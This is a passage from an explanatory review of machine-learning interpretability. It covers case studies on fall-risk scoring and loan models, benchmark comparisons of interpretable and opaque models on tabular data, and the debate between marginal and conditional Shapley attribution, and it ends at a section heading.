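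Zhong and colleagues propose keeping the interpretable model but making its explanations narrower. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It could tell a 19-year-old applicant with a lower income that the reason was "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". Meeting both conditions guarantees a refusal, but the explanation reveals only what happens to young people on low incomes. If 1,000 people in the lender's data have incomes that low and 60 of them are 20 or under, the explanation reveals 60 decisions instead of 1,000. The researchers' program looks for the extra conditions that reduce this number the most without making the explanation too long. They tested the method against three attack strategies and found that it helped protect the model.

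They count the longer reason as completely faithful because the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and another for everyone else without changing any decisions. But the age condition is unnecessary, like the extra tests that Izza and colleagues removed from tree paths, and it might lead the applicant to conclude wrongly that turning 21 would help. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but the notice wouldn't correct that misunderstanding.

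### A hospital's fall-risk score

At Johns Hopkins hospitals, nurses assess each patient's risk of falling once per shift. Their form has 18 yes-or-no items, each worth a fixed number of points, and the total puts the patient at low, moderate or high risk. The form's designers did not fit the points to patient data. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) fitted new points to records from three hospitals, keeping the form's structure and its cut-offs of 6 and 13 points. They allowed no negative points and required a more serious level of a problem to earn at least as many points as a milder level of the same problem.

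They compared the new points with the current form and a boosted ensemble. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a random high-risk patient a higher score than a random low-risk patient:

| | The form's 18 items | With 22 further items from patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Current points | 0.86 | |
| New points | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Boosted ensemble | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The new points closed more than half of the gap between the current form and the best ensemble. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues favour them over the ensemble because nurses could keep their familiar scoring system and risk categories, and staff could easily check how a score was calculated. The ensemble is available in standard software but needs specialists to deploy and maintain it.

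Here is how the score would change for a patient in their seventies with three other risk factors, using the new points for the original 18 items:

| Item | Current points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 to 79 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Takes one drug that raises the risk of falling | 3 | 2.0 |
| Needs help to move | 2 | 6.5 |
| Altered awareness of surroundings | 1 | 4.0 |
| Total | 8 | 13.5 |

The patient moves from moderate to high risk, and a nurse can see that the change comes from mobility and awareness.

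Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also argue that the new points are more robust. When they varied the definition of a high-risk patient, no item's share of the total points changed by more than 2.9 percentage points, while one feature's share of the ensemble's SHAP importance changed by 24 percentage points. These are different measures, though, and the two features that changed most in the ensemble both describe mobility, so importance may have shifted from one to the other. The ensemble's predictions could have been much more stable than its attributions.

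Surprisingly, a fall in the six months before admission is worth 5 points on the current form but 0 on the new one. The researchers' definition of high risk may explain this. Patients fell in fewer than 1% of the hospital stays, and preventive care can hide how likely a patient was to fall, as treatment did in the pneumonia case. The researchers therefore classified patients mainly by the care they received. High-risk patients received at least six intensive measures, such as bed alarms or constant observation, in each three-day period for at least half of their stay. Low-risk patients received no more than one.

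The new points therefore largely predict which patients staff chose to protect. A previous fall may add nothing to that prediction once the other items are known, and might have had a negative weight if the method had allowed one.

The results for actual falls are less clear than the AUC figures. Of the 498 patients who fell, the current form rated 183 as high risk and the new points, using the same 18 items, rated 244. But the new points also rated more patients as high risk overall, 12,673 compared with 7,298, so the share of high-risk patients who fell dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%. The lower share doesn't show that the new points are worse, because extra care may have prevented falls among the patients they rate as high risk.

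The ensemble's advantage of 0.03 has the same weakness, since it comes mostly from predicting the care that patients received. Keeping the form may therefore prevent as many falls as using the ensemble, or nearly as many, but a trial would have to measure this. The form also lets a nurse see that previous falls no longer count and question the change before a hospital adopts it.

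## Whether an interpretable model costs accuracy

Half of the practitioners Habiba and colleagues interviewed said that making a system more explainable often makes it less accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued since 2019 that this is usually false for the kind of data behind decisions about bail, loans and medical treatment. Rudin's 2019 article in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence relies on two premises:

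1. Post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to an opaque model.
2. When the features are meaningful, simple models usually predict about as well as opaque ones.

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, on the premises that opaque models are not much more accurate and that explanations of them are imperfect. The conclusion needs both premises, because a hospital might reasonably put up with imperfect explanations if an opaque model were much more accurate, and would have less reason to give up the opaque model if the explanations were perfect.

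### Whether an explanation can be faithful

Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that an explanation that matched the model on every case would amount to the same model, so people could use it and discard the original. A simpler explanation has to disagree with the model in some cases. If it is right about only 90% of borrowers, a borrower who reads it can't tell whether it is right about them.

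Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a way to measure this loss. They read each feature's effect off an explanation, add up the effects, and check how well the total reproduces the model's output on new cases. One explanation they tested is the partial dependence plot. It sets a feature to each of its values in turn, leaves the other features as they are in the data, and plots the average prediction. Suppose an opaque model computes

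$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$$

and the two features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The three terms are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the output has a variance of 3. The plot for x₁ averages over x₂, which leaves only x₁, and the plot for x₂ leaves only x₂. Together they give x₁ + x₂, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Selbæk and Hammer proved that no other sum of one curve per feature can do better when the features are independent. The missing third comes from the product, which no curve for a single feature can show.

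An analyst who had fitted an additive model in the first place would have lost the same third. The opaque model still uses the product to predict, but people who see only its curves learn no more than the additive model would have told them. (With correlated features the proof no longer holds. On 13 real data sets, SHAP reproduced the models best, and nearly half of the results for methods other than partial dependence beat the supposed limit.)

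Checking an explanation's quality is also difficult. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether six quality measures detected the damage. One established measure failed to detect shuffled curves, and measures that reward simplicity gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones.

However, some explanations are much simpler than the model and still completely true of it. One example is a sufficient reason, such as "an income below $5,000 guarantees a refusal", which programs can already compute for boosted ensembles. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, use a stricter standard, under which a faithful explanation must describe the model's behaviour over its whole range of inputs. A sufficient reason for one refusal doesn't meet that standard because it leaves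 out how the model treats everyone else. The first premise is therefore right about explanations that stand in for the whole model, which an auditor needs, but wrong about explanations that state one true fact, which may be all that a rejected borrower needs.

### Why an accurate simple model is likely to exist

Rudin's theoretical case for the second premise depends on the size of the Rashomon set. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, let F be the class of models under consideration, and let f* be the best model in it. For a tolerance ε that the analyst chooses, the Rashomon set is

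$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

If the best model misclassifies 20% of borrowers and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%.

The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a model that someone can read. Suppose that one in every 1,000 models in the class belongs to the set, that 5,000 models in the class are simple, and that the simple ones are as good as a random selection. The chance that none of them belongs to the set is

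$$(1 - 0.001)^{5000} \approx 0.007$$

so an accurate simple model almost certainly exists. If only one model in a million belonged to the set, the chance of finding a simple one would be about 0.5%.

Simple models aren't a random selection, so these figures only illustrate the idea. The argument holds only if simple models are varied enough that a large set of accurate models is likely to include one. It fails if every accurate model depends on something no simple model can express, such as a complicated combination of 20 features.

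Noise in the outcome tends to make the Rashomon set larger. For example, whether borrowers default depends partly on later events, such as losing a job, that the application form can't record, so even the best model makes many mistakes and a cruder one may make only a few more. When very different programs all reach about the same accuracy, that is a rough sign that the set is large, and an analyst has good reason to look for a simple model before settling for an opaque one.

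### Measurements on tabular data

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a named feature. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a public collection of data sets. Suppose that always guessing the most common answer is wrong 30% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time. A simple model with 90% of the complex model's improvement over guessing is wrong 12% of the time. Whether two extra mistakes per 100 cases matter depends on the decision being made.

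Additive models have since narrowed the gap. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on 20 data sets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers with results from 430 data sets and found no significant difference, on average, between additive models and neural networks. The review also cites studies in which ensembles of trees beat neural networks on tabular data, so its finding is limited evidence that additive models are as accurate as the best alternatives.

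Boosted ensembles are therefore the more important comparison. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared them with the explainable boosting machine (EBM) on 40 data sets. The EBM builds an additive model's curves from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of features. It had an average AUC of 0.9188, and two boosted ensembles had 0.9174 and 0.9168. On the 24 real-world data sets, one of the ensembles led by about 0.001.

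Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, ran a more detailed comparison on one problem. They fitted ten kinds of model to a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. They then repeated the exercise with fewer features. Here are the AUC figures for four of the models:

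| | All 39 features | 37 features | 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Additive model (EBM) | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| Boosted ensemble (XGBoost) | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| Pre-trained neural network (TabICL) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The first reduction removed two features, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which may result from the heart attack rather than warn of it. Statisticians call this target leakage. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, while the best and worst of the ten models with 37 features differed by 0.0045, so the choice of features affected the score about ten times as much as the choice of model.

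The performance gap between interpretable and complex models varies more in clinical studies with fewer patients. In *Association and discriminative value of insulin resistance surrogate markers for aortic stiffness*, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.931 and a boosted ensemble had 0.938, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Clinical risk stratification of stroke caregiver distress*, the corresponding AUCs were 0.733 and 0.890. Two other non-linear models also reached about 0.89, so logistic regression seems to miss some of the problem's structure.

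Averages over many data sets hide cases like the second one. They can also reflect what researchers choose to publish. The review of 143 papers cites Rudin's view that publication bias often exaggerates the advantage of complex models. Papers that introduce a new interpretable model could be biased the other way.

### Where a simple formula collapses

In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested two interpretable models and several opaque ones on seven public data sets. They scored the models by macro F1, which is 1 for a perfect model. Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, so a model can't do well just by guessing the most common class.

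| | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Boosted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| High or low income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

Logistic regression comes within 0.04 of the boosted ensemble on the first three data sets and falls far behind on the last three. On car ratings, however, a single decision tree does nearly as well as the ensemble, so logistic regression's failure there doesn't apply to all interpretable models. Part of that failure may come from how the program coded the data, since every feature in the car data is a category. If a program numbers "high", "low" and "medium" alphabetically as 0, 1 and 2, a single coefficient can't capture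 the order from low to high.

The gesture data count more against the second premise, because the formula and the tree both do badly on them. Elhadri and colleagues didn't test an additive model, which might have closed some of the gap. On the forest data, the tree does fairly well, but a tree fitted to 581,012 cases can easily grow too large for anyone to read.

An analyst who wants an interpretable model has to decide which kind to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 real data sets. The study included no opaque models, so it shows how much accuracy an analyst can lose by choosing the wrong interpretable model, but not how much they can lose by choosing an interpretable model over an opaque one.

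There was a clear ranking among models that predicted numbers. The EBM came first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data. Decision trees and plain linear formulas were in the last group. The order stayed mostly the same when the test cases came from a range of outcomes left out of the training data.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM did slightly better than the other models and naive Bayes did poorly, but the rest had no consistent ranking. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict how well models would do on a data set from properties such as its size. These properties explained 64% of the variation in performance when the outcome was a number, but only 28% when it was yes or no. A bank that wants an interpretable model of default should therefore try several kinds on its own data.

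### A short tree or dozens of curves

The results most favourable to Rudin come mainly from additive models, which can be much harder to understand than a short formula or a small tree. In the heart attack study, the additive model used 37 features, plus terms for some of the 666 possible pairs of features, which the program selected. The model is decomposable in Lipton's sense, because a doctor could study any one of its curves, but it is not simulatable, because nobody could work out a patient's risk by hand from all of them in reasonable time.

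Very compact models seem to lose some accuracy. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* introduced two models with strict size limits. They had 14 to 28 times fewer parts to read than the EBM and the boosted ensembles, and their average AUC was 0.006 to 0.014 lower. A single decision tree can lose much more. In the study of aortic stiffness, the tree had an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.931 for logistic regression.

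Some of these losses come from interactions between features. *BAM* (2026) predicts using functions of two features at a time. It beat standard additive models by a large margin on bicycle rentals, although it was about level with them overall. Demand at 8 a.m. probably depends on whether people are going to work, so separate curves for the hour and the day would miss much of the pattern. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate the data. Adding terms for larger groups of features helps, but these terms are hard to plot and read.

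Elhadri and colleagues propose XNNTab, a neural network that is interpretable only in a loose sense. It turns a case's features into new internal ones, then adds these up with weights, as a linear model does. A separate program describes each internal feature with a short rule, such as "unmarried, aged 37 or under, and fewer than 12 years of education". XNNTab came within 0.02 of the boosted ensemble on six of the study's seven data sets.

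On the forest data, an average of 115 of these internal features are active in each decision, so a reader would have to read as many as 115 rules. The rules are also incomplete. The one just quoted covers only 61% of the training cases that strongly activate its internal feature, and another covers 24%. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that they extract the rules post hoc and that some internal features get no rule. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations therefore applies to part of a model that its designers call fully interpretable.

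### Images, language and pre-trained models

Rudin's second premise is about meaningful features, and individual pixels aren't meaningful. The brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether a photograph shows a cat, and its contribution depends on thousands of other pixels. Image classification also has little of the noise that helps simple models, since people can label most photographs correctly. The same is true of much language, and no one has built a short formula or small decision tree that can answer questions as a language model does.

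Rudin advocates interpretable neural networks for images, as well as formulas and trees. One kind compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so a person can see which comparisons led to the answer. But the network's measure of similarity is complicated, and a person may not know whether two parts matched in colour, shape or something else.

Tabular foundation models are a newer challenge to the premise on tabular data, where it is strongest. These are large neural networks that developers train in advance, often on millions of artificial data sets. Given a table of past cases and their outcomes, such a model can predict new cases without further training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports that one recent version can handle 50,000 cases and matches complex ensembles tuned for four hours.

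So far, additive models have kept up in accuracy on some problems. In the heart attack study, the pre-trained TabICL beat the additive model by only 0.001 with 37 features, and it took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second. On a larger benchmark, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) placed an additive model with interaction terms in the top third of about 30 methods, though several others ranked higher. The paper also reports that the model's additive structure was an advantage over a boosted ensemble when the test data differed from the training data, which could matter a great deal to a hospital whose mix of patients changes over time.

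Researchers are also making foundation models easier to inspect. Miftachov and colleagues replaced the final step of one with a weighted average of past outcomes:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If the model gives three past borrowers weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first defaulted, the predicted risk is 50%, and a loan officer can look up all three borrowers. On 55 data sets, this version performed about as well as existing foundation models. But an opaque network still determines which past borrowers count as similar, so the loan officer can see whose outcomes counted but not why. If the model spreads its weight over thousands of borrowers, the list is also too long to inspect.

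Another foundation model, GAMformer, is an opaque network that produces the curves of an additive model. A person can read these curves like those of any other additive model and see how it makes predictions, but can't see how the network arrived at them.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if both premises hold for a data set, someone might reply that testing a model matters more than understanding how it works. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. A hospital could likewise use an opaque model if trials showed that patients did better with it.

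The comparison works only if the hospital runs such a trial. Most predictive models are tested only on held-out records, which can't reveal every serious fault. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk would have passed, because asthma patients in the held-out records had received the same aggressive treatment. Someone who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have questioned the model before anyone used it.

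The apartment experiments showed that people can read a model and still miss such faults. In the heart attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues identified the leaking features by considering what each one recorded and when, which an analyst can do without reading any model. Dozens of earlier studies had reported an AUC of about 0.89 on this kind of data.

The same study shows that people can sometimes correct an opaque model without reading it. With one cut-off for everyone, the additive model detected 75% of past heart attacks among women and 89% among men. Reading the model helped to explain this gap, because the researchers could see that sex affected its predictions in combination with age, general health and smoking. Deleting every term that involved sex only reduced the gap to about four percentage points, because other features still carried information about sex. Also adjusting the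 model's baseline for each sex reduced it to about one point. But using a separate cut-off for each sex reduced the gap just as much in the opaque model, a boosted ensemble.

The evidence supports a weaker version of Rudin's conclusion. For a high-stakes decision based on tabular data, practitioners should try several good interpretable models first, and anyone who prefers an opaque model should have to show that it is enough of an improvement to matter. Where a thorough search still leaves a large gap, as it might with the gesture data, they have to weigh the interpretable model's extra errors against the faults that people might catch by reading it. No general rule can settle this, because both depend on the decision.

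### What a large Rashomon set means for readers

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find an interpretable model but harder to learn about the world from it. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the best linear model gives each a coefficient of 0.3. Moving an amount t from one coefficient to the other raises the average squared error by

$$2t^2(1 - \rho)$$

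If the outcome also has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the best model accounts for 34% of the variation. Coefficients of 0.52 and 0.08, in either order, account for 33%. An analyst who tolerates a loss of one percentage point could therefore report that the first feature matters over six times as much as the second, or the reverse.

Correlated features also make coefficients hard to estimate from a small sample, but even with unlimited data, models with nearly the same accuracy could weight the features differently. The case for choosing a simple model depended on tolerating a small loss of accuracy, and the same tolerance admits these models. An analyst who accepted only the single best model, which has equal coefficients, would exclude them, but would lose that reason for choosing a simple model.

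Additive models can disagree in the same way. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared several programs for fitting them in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs*, and warned that it is unclear which explanation to believe when the programs produce contradictory ones. The curves depend partly on the program used, for example on whether it tends to produce smooth lines or sudden jumps. The disagreement is easier to see in decision trees, which can change completely when a few records change.

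A better approach is to report how much a coefficient can vary across the whole Rashomon set. In the example with two features, lowering either coefficient below about 0.07 reduces accuracy by more than one percentage point, so every accurate linear formula with these features gives both some positive weight. This claim is sounder than one based on a single model, but adding a third feature could make one of the two unnecessary, and other kinds of formula might not need both. A feature that every accurate model uses may still only predict the outcome without causing it, as wet ground today can predict rain tomorrow.

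## Causal explanation of the model itself

Finding out what causes a model's output is much easier than finding out whether wet ground causes rain, which would require wetting the ground and waiting a day to see if it rains. For the student who owes $1,500, an analyst can change the student input of the loan formula to 0 and leave the other inputs alone. The predicted risk then rises from 5.8% to 10.5%, so being recorded as a student lowers this applicant's predicted risk by 4.7 percentage points.

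The corresponding claim about the borrower would be much harder to establish. Students may differ from other borrowers in ways the bank doesn't record, such as having parents who pay their debts, and any of these differences could be a confounder. A randomised trial would deal with confounders but would give only an average effect, because nobody can observe the same person both as a student and as a non-student. The formula has neither problem, because only its three inputs affect its output, and an analyst can run the same applicant through it twice, once as a student and once as a non-student.

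*The Explanation Game*, by Watson and Floridi, describes fitted models as complete, precise and forthcoming. A model is complete because only its inputs affect its output, and precise because the same inputs always give the same output. It is forthcoming because it returns an output for any well-formed input, usually quickly and with few resources.

### Systems that are harder to test

Watson says this kind of test is easy when the model is deterministic and isn't retraining during the test, and the analyst can query it at little or no cost. Each of these conditions fails in some deployed systems.

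Some advertising and recommendation systems keep updating on their users' latest clicks. If the output changes when someone queries the system again with a different input, the cause could be the new input or an update between the queries. An engineer at the company can rule out the update by testing a frozen copy of the model, but an outsider usually can't.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers, and an analyst has to compare many runs. Suppose a chatbot advises refusing a loan in 62 of 100 runs when the applicant is 30 and in 55 of 100 when the applicant is 60. The gap of seven percentage points is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. More runs would show whether the difference is real. Watson and Floridi make the same point about statistical models that predict by random sampling.

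COMPAS is a proprietary model that courts in several US states have used to predict reoffending. It does not meet the third condition. Outsiders could not query it freely, so journalists tried to reconstruct it from cases with known scores. According to Watson and Floridi, later studies of the same data disagreed about how much the model relied on race.

Even a model that meets all three conditions can be hard to test for the effect of a feature it doesn't contain. If a model uses postcode but not race, an analyst has no race input to change. To find out how an applicant's race affects the prediction, the analyst has to add an assumption about the world, namely how race affects where people live.

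### Inputs that cannot occur together

An analyst can also set a model's inputs to combinations that no real case has. Permutation importance does this routinely when it shuffles a feature's values. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes sex would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

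Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in simulations where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had a weight of 1, and two of those five were strongly correlated. Random forests (ensembles that average many trees) and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. A fitted linear model ranked all the features correctly.

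They explain the error with a smaller example. Suppose the outcome depends only on x₁, and x₂ is closely correlated with x₁. In real cases, the two values are usually both low or both high, so the forest has almost no data on cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂. When shuffling produces such a case, some trees group it with the low cases and others with the high ones. The average of their predictions depends partly on x₂, so x₂ looks important.

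This result is correct in the sense that the forest's output does change when x₂ changes, but it changes mostly for inputs that never occur. The result will therefore mislead someone who wants to know how the forest treats real people, but not someone who wants to know what would happen if a faulty data feed scrambled x₂.

Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives that keep the test close to real data. One can remove the feature, train a new model and see how much accuracy falls, or replace each value only with values that are plausible given the other features. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled its values and kept the old model, but fairly unimportant when they trained a new model on the shuffled data. Presumably the new model could get much of that information from other features.

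### An exact copy

The simplest case of the problem is a feature that duplicates another. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

where x₂ is always equal to x₁. Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has defaulted before, once from its own files (x₁) and once from a credit bureau (x₂). The two records always agree, and half of the applicants have a past default, recorded as 1. The model's score is simply x₁.

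Take an applicant with a past default. The score is 1 and the average score is ½, so there is ½ to share between the two features. The Shapley value adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. With two features there are only two orders. If v(S) is the expected score when the features in S are fixed at the applicant's values, then

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big]$$

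$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(2) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(1,2) - v(1)\big]$$

The two versions of the Shapley value differ in how they treat the features outside S. The interventional version, also called marginal, lets them vary as they do among all applicants. The observational version, also called conditional, lets them vary only as they do among applicants who share the fixed values. Here that affects just one number:

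| Features fixed | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Fixing the bureau's record at 1 while x₁ varies freely leaves the average score at ½. Among applicants whose bureau record really is 1, however, x₁ is always 1 too. Marginal attribution therefore gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$$

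and conditional attribution gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14$$

So the marginal version gives the copy nothing, and the conditional version splits the credit equally. (Removing a feature and retraining gives yet another answer. A new model can always use the remaining record, so neither feature seems to matter at all.)

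### Which version is right

SHAP was originally defined with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, which are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectations are the right definition. They distinguish an applicant's true features from the numbers entered into the model. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the true features affect one another, and changing one input leaves the others unchanged. An input that the model never uses should therefore get no credit for the output.

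Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the opposite view and develop better estimates of the conditional version. They want v(S) to be the prediction someone would expect from the model if they knew only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the best such guess, as measured by average squared error. In the example, a person who has seen only the bureau's record can name the applicant's score exactly. Aas and colleagues warn that treating features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

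Both groups ran experiments, but these could hardly have settled the question because each group assumed its own answer was correct. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and treated the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average as the correct attribution, which is exactly the marginal value. Aas and colleagues treated the conditional values as the true ones and measured how closely each method approximated them.

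*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger argument for the conditional version. Suppose the lender replaces its model with one whose score is x₂. Every real applicant gets the same score as before, but marginal attribution now gives all the credit to the bureau's record. The conditional split doesn't change. If x₁ were a person's sex and x₂ a perfect proxy for it, the lender could reduce the marginal credit for sex to zero without treating anyone differently.

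Frye and colleagues came close to doing this with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Marginal attribution's credit for sex fell to zero, while conditional attribution gave similar explanations for both networks.

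They also created a test whose correct answer doesn't come from either formula. Each case had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, and an ensemble of trees learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. Marginal attribution failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise and for two-thirds with more. Conditional attribution failed far less often. The marginal calculation combines parts of different cases, so it can join readings of 0 to readings of 1 and create new outliers.

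### A compromise

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, find fault with both marginal and conditional attribution. They describe earlier work in which researchers built models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs but behaved differently for unrealistic ones. Marginal attribution gave the sensitive feature no credit. Conditional attribution avoids this problem but can give similar credit to two correlated features when the model uses only one.

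Like the marginal version, their own method sets the chosen inputs and lets the others vary freely, but it then discards unrealistic combinations. It should therefore depend less on correlations than the conditional version and be harder to fool than the marginal one. They report that it gives more accurate explanations than existing methods.

The copied feature shows a limit of this compromise. If the analyst fixes the bureau's record at 1, lets the lender's own record vary, and discards every case in which the two disagree, only cases with both records at 1 remain. The expected score is then 1, and the method splits the credit equally between the two records, as the conditional version does.

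If 5% of applicants have mismatched records, the analyst may count every combination as realistic, because all of them occur. The method then discards nothing, and the copy gets no credit. Conditional attribution hardly changes, giving 0.275 to x₁ and 0.225 to x₂. The compromise can therefore jump from one answer to the other depending on where the analyst draws the line between rare and unrealistic.

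### Whether the two versions answer different questions

Watson argues that both sides of this dispute are partly right, because marginal and conditional attribution serve different purposes. Marginal attribution suits an auditor or programmer who wants to know what a model has learned, while conditional attribution suits a scientist who trusts the model and wants to learn about the system it predicts. Chen and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their loan and gene experiments.

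This is largely right, and it explains why better software won't end the dispute. An engineer checking whether the lender can cancel its credit bureau subscription wants the marginal answer, that the score doesn't use the bureau's record. The conditional answer is for someone who wants to know which records reveal an applicant's score, and it is that either record reveals it.

But the census experiment doesn't fit Watson's division neatly. An auditor looking for sex discrimination is asking about the model, so under Watson's rule they should use marginal attribution, which showed no dependence on sex. The auditor's real concern is how the model treats actual people, and two models can treat them identically while using different inputs.

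Conditional attribution doesn't settle the audit either. Sex could get credit because the model uses a stand-in for it, or because sex is correlated with something the lender may legitimately consider, such as income. An auditor would need to compare both versions of the attribution and then find out which inputs carry the information about sex.

### Changing the inside of a neural network

Analysts can intervene on a model's internal parts as well as on its inputs. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey by Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, lists questions about both kinds of intervention. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. An analyst who claims that an activation has a certain function can test the claim by changing that activation and observing the output.

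Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, describe a formal version of this test, which they credit to Geiger and colleagues. The analyst proposes a simpler causal model of what the network does and then makes interchange interventions, which replace an activation from one run with its value from another. If the proposed model correctly predicts the results of these interventions, it is a faithful abstraction of the network.

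For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and an analyst thinks it first adds a and b, stores the result in one activation, and then adds c. The analyst runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and on 10, 20 and 30, which gives 60. If the analyst is right, the activation holds 30 in the second run, and copying it into the first run should change the output from 6 to 30 + 3 = 33. Any other output would show the analyst was wrong.

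This test can distinguish information that a network uses from information that it only contains. If another activation also held a + b but had no connection to the output, an analyst who only observed that activation would find the sum there, but copying its value between runs would not change the output. This is like the lender's two records, except that the duplicate is inside the model.

More than one explanation can pass the test, however. Suppose the network stores a, b and c in three activations and adds them all at the end. An analyst who believes that it first computes a + b can treat the total of the first two activations as that sum. If c is 3, changing this total to 30 gives 33, as predicted. A colleague who believes that it first computes b + c can do the same with the last two activations. If a is 1, changing their total to 50 gives 51, as predicted. Both accounts will pass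 every test of this kind, although the network doesn't compute either sum as a separate step.

Analysts have even more choice if they can combine activations in more complicated ways. Many researchers assume that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that a weighted sum of activations is enough to find a concept. Seet and colleagues report recent work showing that some claims about what a network represents become vacuous without this assumption. An analyst with enough freedom in choosing the combination can make almost any account fit.

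Real networks also tend to represent more concepts than they have units, so one unit can help represent several unrelated concepts. This is called superposition, and it means that intervening on one unit may change several concepts at once. Seet and colleagues note that people can often steer a network's behaviour by adding to its activations without understanding the mechanism. Successful steering shows that a change has an effect, but the analyst may still be wrong about what was changed.

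### What an interpretable model adds

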